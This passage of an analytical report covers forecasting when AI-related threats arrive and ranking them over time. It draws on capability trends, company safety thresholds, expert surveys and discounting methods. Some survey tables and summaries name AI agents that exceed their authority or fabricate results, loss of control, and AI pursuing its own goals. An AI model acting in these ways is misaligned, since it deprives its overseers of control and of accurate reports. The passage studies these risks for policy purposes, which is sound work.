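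The bend may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and extending it would predict future abilities too early. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the test.

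AI's contribution to its own development could produce a more lasting bend. METR investigated this at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

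A less dramatic explanation is that Anthropic's doubling in speed in late 2025 could be a one-off gain from reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread updated since 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and AI agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic could have had the same gain later. Epoch AI also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures showed none.

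The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. After a one-off gain, progress continues at a new, steady pace, so if capability now doubles every four months, four doublings take 16 months and ten take 40. If AI speeds up its own development, each doubling might take 20% less time than the one before. Four doublings would then take about 12 months and ten about 18. Under that rule, any number of doublings would take less than 20 months, so the rule must fail at some point, but past data can't show when.

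### Capability thresholds as dated events

AI companies' safety policies contain *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards. An announcement that a model has reached one appears to give the date on which C(t) passed C*.

AI companies' announcements about dangerous capabilities are usually tentative. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions over biological and chemical risks with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, and over cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Neither company said it had proof that its models had the dangerous abilities.

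When a company says it can't rule out that a new model has a dangerous ability, the date shows only when the company stopped being confident that its models were safe. The ability may have arrived with the new model, or it may still be two models away. The last model the company cleared gives the earliest plausible date for crossing the threshold, but nothing sets a latest date. An analyst who enters May 2025 as the onset of AI-assisted biological weapons would be using the date of a precaution as the date the threat arrived.

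Companies and outsiders can also interpret the same threshold differently. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' investigation that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Vague wording makes such disputes likely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition, so the company decides when it has reached a threshold.

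The EU has asked developers for forecasts as well as declarations. Companies can sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories divide each serious risk into tiers and must say when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The forecasts cover only when a company's own models will arrive, so a regulator would still have to add the delay before a model causes harm.

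### How past forecasts fared

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included questions about AI benchmarks. In 2025, it compared the forecasts with the results. On four AI benchmarks, AI experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, had given it 9.7%.

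One of the four questions was when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median expert predicted 2030 and the median superforecaster 2035. AI reached that level in July 2025. The four misses suggest that dates forecast in 2022 need a large correction, although they are not independent evidence, since the same burst of progress caused all of them.

The institute's 2025 study of biological risk shows how much a timing error can change a risk estimate. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems.

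Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. Tests by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025. An analyst who accepted both the experts' probabilities and their dates would have used a yearly chance of 0.3% for the next five years, which adds up to 1.5%. The correct yearly chance under those probabilities would have been 1.5%, which adds up to 7.3% over five years, so the analyst would have underestimated the risk almost fivefold.

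It is less certain that the 1.5% estimate still applies. An expert who imagined AI matching top virologists in the 2030s may also have imagined great progress by then in laboratory automation and everything else an attacker needs. AI passed the written test in 2025 without most of that progress. The early date is some evidence that the test was an easier milestone than the experts had supposed, and they might have given lower conditional estimates if they had known.

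Forecasts from 2026 went out of date even faster. In mid-January, when the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

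A forecast can be too slow on one measure of progress and far too fast on another. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, described AI taking over AI research within a few years. Mowshowitz judges that the doubled pace at Anthropic came several months ahead of the scenario, but Naam finds that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times what OpenAI and Google observe in real work. A forecasting track record on benchmark questions may therefore not carry over to questions about practical use.

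These records help check longer forecasts. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), participants estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The institute polled them in April and May, so they had not seen later results.

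The fact that earlier forecasts were too slow does not justify simply subtracting five years from these dates. The 2022 questions concerned well-defined tests, while the new milestone depends on the last occupation AI masters, which a single difficult skill could delay. For the same reason, 2050 is a poor guide to when most threats will arrive. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs a system that is good at hacking, whether or not it could also do the work of a judge or diplomat.

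### Assumptions behind a date

Analysts can agree on all the data and still give different dates because they have made different assumptions. Any dated estimate needs to state six of them:

| Assumption | What the analyst should state | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | The measure, the starting date and whether the pace changes | METR's figures put 16-fold growth 12 to 26 months away |
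| Threshold | The capability required and the size of harm it permits | Needing 64-fold growth adds 8 months if capability doubles every four months |
| Access | Who can use the system, and under what restrictions | Downloadable models trail the best closed ones by roughly 3 to 12 months |
| Diffusion | How long people take to adopt the system for this purpose | The delay of 6 to 54 months in the invented example |
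| Defence | How quickly defenders improve | The threshold itself rises over time |
| Policy | Business as usual, or a named set of safeguards | The conditional biological risk falls from 1.5% to 0.4% a year |

In the 2025 biorisk study, the median expert thought that mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, combined with keeping the models proprietary and safeguarded against misuse, would remove most of the added risk. An estimate that assumes policy won't change will look wrong if governments act on it, even if it was right when the analyst made it.

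Better defences can change a threat's arrival date as much as the trend in AI capability does. Suppose capability doubles every four months and must double four times before an attack is possible. If defences stay the same, that takes 16 months. If better security doubles the required capability once a year, the gap closes by only two doublings a year, and the attack becomes possible after 24 months. If the requirement also doubled every four months, the threat would never arrive. AI that helps defenders find and repair flaws could raise the requirement quickly at well-funded companies but hardly at all at small hospitals, so the threat would reach the hospitals sooner.

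When a threat arrives also depends on who can use the capability. Mythos Preview could exploit software flaws in April 2026, but it was available only to vetted organisations, so criminals could not sign up to use it. Restricting access postpones harm from people outside those organisations, and it gives defenders a head start only if they use the time to patch. It does much less to delay a threat that could begin inside the developer, such as loss of control, because the developer's staff have the most capable systems first.

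With this many uncertain steps, a single date is misleading. An analyst can instead give the probability of onset by the end of each year, and allow for the chance that it never comes. Suppose there is a 20% chance of onset by 2028, 50% by 2031 and 80% by 2040. Reporting only the median, 2031, would hide the 20% chance that preparations have to be ready by 2028.

### Threats without a single onset

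Power concentration, like gradual loss of control, has no single event whose date could be estimated. A company or a ruling party could use AI to replace the workers, officials and soldiers whose cooperation it once needed, without any single replacement being decisive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group controls 10% of a country's important decisions through its AI systems and that its share grows by four percentage points a year. It reaches 30% after five years, 50% after ten and 70% after fifteen. Someone who thinks control becomes dangerous at 30% and someone who puts the threshold at 70% will disagree about the onset by ten years, even if they accept the same forecast. In this case the estimated date depends mostly on the choice of threshold, whereas under fast exponential growth a mistake about the threshold would shift it by only months.

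The formula g(C(t)) also fails here, because the harm depends on more than how capable AI is at the time. Two countries with identical AI systems could end up with very different distributions of power, depending on who had owned the systems in earlier years and what courts, unions and voters had done about it. An analyst would therefore have to model the whole sequence of events. Lost power can also help its new holders take more, so the share lost may grow slowly for years and then speed up.

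An analyst can estimate when the share will pass several stated levels and how hard the concentration would be to reverse at each, but better measurement would not produce a true date of onset. The most useful date for planning would probably be the last one on which ordinary elections or courts could still undo the concentration, though people may recognise it only after it has passed.

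## What panels of experts and forecasters say

When a threat has no record of past harm and no agreed causal model, analysts can still ask people who have studied it to estimate its probability. Several groups have done this for AI. The estimates for a "catastrophe" by 2030 range from well under 1% to more than 20%, so it matters who answered and exactly what they were asked.

### The Delphi study

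The largest study comparing many AI threats is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The results were published in June 2026. To qualify, experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions are hard to explain.

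The experts answered for two scenarios. One was business as usual. In the other, "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Experts in the area | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
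| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. The intervals show how much the averages might change with another sample of similar experts, not how accurate the experts are. The intervals for the top four risks overlap so much that their order is uncertain.

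The category closest to loss of control, AI systems that pursue their own goals, is missing from the table because its average severity was lower. Yet the experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe, higher than for false information. The order changed again when all 272 experts picked the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and power centralisation came second. Overreliance on AI came eighth, compared with 20th by severity.

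Mitigations lowered the estimates for every risk. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, but five risks stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The size of each fall is a poor guide to where money would do most good. The researchers described the mitigations in one sentence, so different experts probably imagined different policies, and nobody had to estimate what the policies would cost. A risk that starts at 21.5% also has more room to fall than one that starts at 10%.

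The averages conceal wide disagreement. According to Saeri and colleagues, the experts differed most on the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical precedent. If all 120 experts on dangerous capabilities answered, the width of the interval implies a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of roughly 26 percentage points, which is larger than the average of 21.5%. Since nobody can answer below zero, many experts must have answered far below the average and a minority far above it. For example, if 30% of them said 60% and the other 70% said 5%, the average would be 21.5% and the spread about right, but the median answer would be 5%.

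The experts' comments on AI systems that pursue their own goals help explain the split. Some argued that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm comes from human values in the model. Others expected that by 2030 AI systems would work unaided on engineering tasks for 40 to 80 hours, long enough for sustained attacks on infrastructure. The experts still disagreed after three rounds of feedback.

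*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT team's own summary, argues that most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable" and require action. However, Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and the 10% line as a reference level rather than an objective threshold. The frameworks they cite come from dam safety, where engineers can check their estimates against past failures.

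### What a single five-year window hides

The experts estimated how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years (2025-2030)", according to MIT FutureTech. Saeri and colleagues chose five years because a shorter period might have tied experts too closely to current systems, while a longer one would have added a lot of uncertainty. But a single figure for the whole period is compatible with very different timings. If the hazard rate h is the same every year, a total of 21.5% means

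1 − (1 − h)^5 = 0.215, so h = 4.7% a year

The same total could also come from a risk that doubles every year, or from one that is zero until the last year. If the yearly chance then stays at its fifth-year level, the three patterns look like this:

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Total after 2 years | Total after 5 years | Total after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% every year | 9% | 21.5% | 38% |
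| Doubles each year, from 0.8% to 11.7% | 2% | 21.5% | 58% |
| Zero for four years, then 21.5% | 0% | 21.5% | 77% |

If a defence takes three years to build, there is a 13.5% chance under the steady pattern that the catastrophe comes before the defence is ready, and no chance under the last pattern. A government can't learn from the Delphi results which pattern it faces, or whether dangerous capabilities or false information is likely to do catastrophic harm first.

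The question was also unclear about whether experts should add up harm over the five years. A threat that costs $25 billion a year would cost $125 billion over that period. An expert who uses the total would call the threat catastrophic, but for one who uses yearly losses, $25 billion falls in the rubric's gap between "severe" and "catastrophic".

Some of the harm had also begun before the window opened. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panellist who called the question "severely flawed" for this reason. If 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 a year each lose a year's work to AI, the loss is $10 million, which already counts as "substantial" on the rubric even if everyone else gains. For a threat like this, it is more useful to ask how fast the losses will grow.

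### The Australian stress test

The AI Legislation Stress Test, a smaller exercise published by Good Ancestors in August 2025, surveyed 64 experts in fields including AI, public policy, cybersecurity and law about five threats to Australia. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), a Strategist article by people behind the test, says the test used the method of the UK government's National Risk Assessment. Experts first judged how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm (roughly nine or more deaths or A$20 million in losses) in Australia within five years. They then judged how bad the harm would be if it happened.

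| Threat | Experts who gave moderate harm a chance of 55% or more | Experts who expected at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in losses if it happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents that make errors or fabricate results | 71% | 48% |
| Misuse of downloadable models | 52% | 67% |
| AI agents that exceed their authority | 47% | 43% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% |

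The percentages in the table are shares of experts, not probabilities. Overall, the panel estimated a 40–50% chance of at least moderate harm from access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a 10–20% chance from loss of control. Loss of control had the worst median severity, "catastrophic", based on a narrow majority of 54%. If all 64 experts answered, three or four lower ratings would have reduced that median.

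According to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), the experts' top policy priority was access to dangerous capabilities. Expected deaths don't clearly support or contradict that choice. The median expert estimated that such access would kill between 201 and 1,000 Australians a year if it caused harm. With a 45% chance of harm and 600 deaths, roughly the middle of that range, the expected toll is 270 deaths a year. Loss of control, with a 15% chance, would have to kill 1,800 people a year to match that. The survey can't show which threat is worse, because its "catastrophic" level starts at 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit.

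The Strategist also compares the results with other national risks, using the UK's national risk assessment because Australia doesn't have one. The comparison places loss of control alongside pandemics in both likelihood and consequence, and the other AI threats near attacks on critical infrastructure or large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. All five AI threats rank above terrorist attacks on public transport.

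The comparison with pandemics has two weaknesses. First, the 10–20% is the chance of about nine or more deaths, while "catastrophic" describes the severity the median expert expected if that threshold were passed. Multiplying or plotting the two together treats every loss of control that kills nine people as if it killed over a thousand. Second, the comparison is between a survey of AI and policy specialists in one country and a government assessment from another.

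The stress test and the Delphi study both rank dangerous capabilities highly, but they don't independently confirm each other. Alexander Saeri, the first author of the Delphi paper, contributed to the stress test, and Greg Sadler, who led the stress test, co-authored the Delphi paper. Good Ancestors also campaigns for an Australian AI Act.

### What forecasters say

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered disasters as well as AI benchmarks. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions in four stages, as Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe, and they could earn money by persuading others. Two critics of such forecasts, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, give the results for human extinction in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*:

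| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.25% | Close to zero |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| 75th percentile | 12% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds during months of argument. A follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to basic differences in worldview, many of which had little to do with AI.

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which will repeatedly survey AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. The panel's founders, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

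LEAP's questions about harm have dates. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming that such an event happens by 2050, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying gives the experts' approximate overall chances:

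- by 2031: 0.62 × 0.25 = 15.5%
- by 2035: 0.62 × 0.50 = 31%
- by 2050: 62%

These figures imply a hazard rate of 3% to 5% a year throughout, so the experts apparently expected neither a long safe period nor a sudden jump in risk. Multiplying medians gives only an approximation, but the Delphi study doesn't allow even that. The forecasters most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, then from military systems. They thought it less likely to come from transport accidents or from people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

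The experts gave separate estimates, under slow and rapid AI progress, for a far larger catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
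| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the risk up to 2030 about 12 times as high, but the risk up to 2100 only five times as high. In the rapid scenario, the yearly risk is about 0.2% until 2050 and about half that afterwards, so experts who expect rapid progress see the next few decades as the most dangerous.

The median LEAP expert expected losses from fraud and other cybercrime reported to the FBI to rise from about $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and to $70 billion if it is rapid. The $24 billion difference estimates how much rapid progress would add, but excludes losses from criminals' use of AI that would occur even if progress is slow. Experts also gave a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

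The panel's experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If they are right, there is about an even chance that the Delphi study's business-as-usual scenario will have ended within its five-year period.

### Why the numbers differ

LEAP's forecasts are good evidence of how much the threshold for harm matters, because the same panel answered questions with different thresholds. Its experts' answers imply a 15.5% chance by 2031 of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, but a 0.08% to 1% chance by 2030 of one that kills a tenth of humanity. The first probability is between 15 and 200 times the second, and nearly all of that difference is due to the threshold.

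The Delphi study's lower threshold for deaths helps explain why its figures are higher than the tournament's, but not why they are higher than LEAP's. Its threshold was 20,000 times that of LEAP's harm event for deaths and the same for financial loss, yet its experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance. Some may have been thinking of the rubric's other areas of harm, such as a collapse of democracy, or of losses that build up without any single event.

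The figures are also different kinds of average. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. A few very high estimates can raise a mean a lot but hardly move a median. In the invented example where 30% of experts say 60% and the rest say 5%, the mean is more than four times the median.

*Selection*, or who ends up on the panel, may push the Delphi figures up further. Of the 826 invitees the researchers could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. If those 163 gave an average of 21.5% and the other 663 would have given 5%, the average for all 826 would have been about 8%, though nobody knows what the others would have said. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than other experts, and that specialists may worry most about their own subject.

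Experts and superforecasters also disagree when they answer the same question, but only about extreme outcomes. The tournament's median expert gave extinction a probability eight times as high as the median superforecaster's. Superforecasters gave a slightly higher estimate than experts for LEAP's much smaller harm event. So the gap on extinction doesn't come from experts being more alarmed about AI in general.

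It would help to know which group is better *calibrated*. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. The superforecasters' record of accuracy is some reason to trust them over specialists, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that this record covers only short periods. On the tournament's AI benchmarks, the superforecasters also underestimated progress by more than the experts did. An analyst could give the experts more weight on capabilities and the superforecasters more on how societies respond, but neither group has a track record of forecasting catastrophes.

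### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not use probabilities of extinction from AI at all, though they don't object to such forecasts as academic work or to companies using them. They argue that, to be legitimate, a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's number is not a justification unless it has some basis. They consider three possible bases.

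One basis for a forecast is a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to give a rate. A car insurer, for example, can calculate accident rates from the records of millions of drivers. For extinction from AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

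A reliable model could make up for the lack of cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help researchers estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nothing comparable exists for AI, where the main unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it.

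Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record on ordinary questions can't show that a forecaster is good at estimating tiny probabilities. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does too unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. G therefore exaggerates the risk of a one-in-a-million event 10,000-fold. Yet telling the two apart with confidence would take about 100 million forecasts using the *logarithmic score*, which grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

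The reason is that G's mistake rarely matters. Let ε be G's minimum, 0.01. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only a fraction ε of events fall below it, and on those events G's average penalty is also of order ε. F's advantage per forecast is therefore about ε². Random variation in the average of N scores is about √(0.1 ÷ N), and it has to be much smaller than ε²:

√(0.1 ÷ N) ≪ ε², which requires N of the order of 1 ÷ ε⁴ = 100 million

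The number is huge only because F and G forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a chance below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. Forecasting organisations could therefore test whether someone exaggerates small risks in general. But Narayanan and Kapoor's reference-class objection would still apply, because skill at forecasting a thousand other rare events may not carry over to AI.

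They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring encourages unsure forecasters to lean high, because anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

Small errors in estimates of extinction risk matter because so many lives are at stake. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, while a 0.01% chance means 800,000. A cost-benefit analysis could justify stopping AI development at the first figure but not at the second, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no evidence that a government could use to choose between them. They prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and are useful even if the risk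 is negligible.

### Decisions without numbers

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies that the critics make forecasts too. Molly Hickman worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus and, before that, the Forecasting Research Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and what range they mean. Words such as "negligible" also imply a probability, but each reader interprets them differently.

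The same is true of decisions. Suppose a measure costs C and would remove a share r of the chance of a catastrophe that costs L. On a cost-benefit view, it is worth adopting if the chance of catastrophe is above

p = C ÷ (r × L)

If a measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the break-even probability is 0.02%. A government that rejects the measure as not worth the money is implicitly assuming a lower probability. A rough range may be enough to decide. If every credible estimate is above 0.02%, the measure is worth its cost whichever estimate is right.

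This reply doesn't entirely refute Narayanan and Kapoor. A government can reject a measure because it violates people's rights, without assuming any probability for the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, but that is a view about what governments owe their citizens. Someone who thinks governments owe citizens protection from disasters could put the burden on the other side. A reader of their essay argued that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a good policy should also be useful if the risk turns out to be high.

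Hickman adds that a forecast is useful partly because it changes. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, when newspapers were still publishing confident predictions both ways. Russia invaded on 24 February. Forecasts can combine conflicting news well, as this one did, but wars have precedents, and everyone learned the answer within weeks. Her better suggestion for AI is that forecasters state in advance which events would change their estimates. If one person expects an AI-enabled cyberattack to shut down the US power grid for a day and another doesn't, the outcome will be evidence of whose view of AI is more accurate.

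### Which threats the objection covers

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies fully to extinction and catastrophic loss of control, where there are no past cases, no tested model and no feedback. It hardly applies to fraud, because the FBI publishes losses every year and anyone can check LEAP's forecasts for 2026, 2028 and 2031 against them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasting economic effects and AI milestones, provided the questions are clear and the tests resemble real work.

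Other threats fall in between. Large cyberattacks have precedents, though few have caused close to $100 billion in damage. For biological attacks, experts can estimate separate steps and check some of them in trials, but the chance that someone attempts a mass-casualty attack remains largely a guess. Many democracies have become authoritarian, which provides a baseline for power centralisation, but how much AI would add to that baseline is a guess.

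The objection can therefore apply to only part of an estimate. The Delphi panel's 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks covers everything from costly hacking to engineered pandemics, and analysts can compare only the hacking with loss records. If experts gave separate figures for the two, a government could rely on the hacking figure without having to accept the pandemic one.

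## Turning the estimates into a ranking over time

Loss records, causal models and expert panels can all supply a yearly probability of harm and a severity. To compare threats over several years, an analyst multiplies the two numbers for each year and adds up the results:

expected harm up to horizon T = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_T x_T

Here pₜ is the chance that the harm occurs in year t and xₜ is its severity. If a threat could cause harms of differing severity, each year's entry is the expected harm for that year. The ranking of two threats can depend on the last year included in the sum.

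### Two threats that change places

The numbers in this example are invented. Threat A costs $20 billion every year. Threat B costs nothing for three years, then carries a 2% chance each year of a $2 trillion loss, an expected loss of $40 billion a year.

| Horizon | Expected harm from A | Expected harm from B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $60 billion | $0 |
| 5 years | $100 billion | $80 billion |
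| 6 years | $120 billion | $120 billion |
| 10 years | $200 billion | $280 billion |

A is the larger threat over five years and B over ten. If A costs a dollars a year, and B costs b dollars a year in expectation after a delay of d years, the totals are equal at

T = d × b ÷ (b − a)

With $20 billion for A and $40 billion for B, B catches up with A after twice the delay before B's onset. If B were one year away, it would catch up after two years, and if five years away, after ten. A two-year error in forecasting B's onset therefore moves the crossing by four years.

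The crossing also depends on B's yearly chance:

| Yearly chance of B after the delay | Delay of 1 year | Delay of 3 years | Delay of 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never | Never | Never |
| 1.5% | 3 years | 9 years | 15 years |
| 2% | 2 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| 4% | 1.3 years | 4 years | 6.7 years |

No record of past incidents could tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance, yet at 1% B never catches up.

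These sums assume that B could happen more than once. If it can happen only once, the chance that it happens within ten years is 13.2% instead of 14%, and the expected harm falls from $280 billion to $264 billion. The correction is small here but would be large for a threat with a high hazard rate.

### When discounting matters

Governments usually give later costs and benefits less weight than earlier ones. They convert an amount in year t into its *present value* using a yearly discount rate r:

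present value = amount ÷ (1 + r)^t

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting*, which British officials use to appraise public spending, sets a discount rate of 3.5% a year for the first 30 years. At that rate, a $100 billion loss ten years from now counts as $71 billion today.

Discounting at this rate barely changes the example. The ten-year totals fall to $166 billion for A and $221 billion for B, and the crossing moves from 6 years to about 6.3. A one-year error in B's delay would move the crossing by about two years. Over longer periods the rate matters much more. A $100 billion loss 30 years away counts as $36 billion at 3.5% but $64 billion at 1.5%.

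The 3.5% discount rate has three parts: 0.5 points for impatience, 2 points because people will probably be richer, and 1 point mainly for catastrophic risk. The UK government explains that a larger allowance for catastrophe implies that society should consume more now. This is awkward for anyone trying to prevent catastrophes, because the chance of disaster becomes a reason to value later protection less.

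In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) instead recommend a rate of 3% for ordinary projects and 1.5% for "social insurance", meaning measures that protect society from severe shocks, such as preparing for pandemics. Their reason is that these measures bring benefits when many people have become poor, and money is worth more to people in that position. Defences against an AI catastrophe seem to qualify for the lower rate. In the example, a rate of 1.5% would raise B's ten-year total from $221 billion to $252 billion.

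For irreversible harms such as extinction or lock-in, Freeman and Groom prefer *real options* analysis, which puts a value on keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose that publishing an AI model for anyone to download would bring $30 billion in benefits, with a 10% chance of enabling $200 billion in harm. Publishing now is worth $10 billion in expectation, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve it. But suppose a year's delay costs $3 billion and allows tests that reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous. The developer could then publish only if it is safe, which is worth

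0.9 × $30 billion − $3 billion = $24 billion

Waiting is better because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### How firm is the ranking?

The inputs are usually ranges, so the analyst needs to check how often the ranking would change within them. One way is to run a Monte Carlo simulation, record which threat has the largest total in each run, and report how often each threat came first.

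A small version shows what this adds. Keep A at $20 billion a year, but let B's delay be one, three or five years and its yearly chance 0.5%, 1% or 4.5%, with all nine combinations equally likely. The average delay is still three years and the average chance still 2%. B's ten-year totals are:

| Yearly chance of B | Delay of 1 year | Delay of 3 years | Delay of 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $90 billion | $70 billion | $50 billion |
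| 1% | $180 billion | $140 billion | $100 billion |
| 4.5% | $810 billion | $630 billion | $450 billion |

B's average is still $280 billion, compared with $200 billion for A, but A ranks first in six of the nine cases. A is therefore probably the larger threat, even though B is larger on average. Someone who wants to minimise expected losses should go by the average, and would be misled by seeing only how often A ranks first.

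The analyst also has to compare expected harm within each run, not simulated losses. With the original 2% chance, B's $2 trillion loss does not occur in 87% of ten-year simulations. Comparing simulated losses would therefore rank A above B in 87% of runs, even if B's loss were a hundred times larger.

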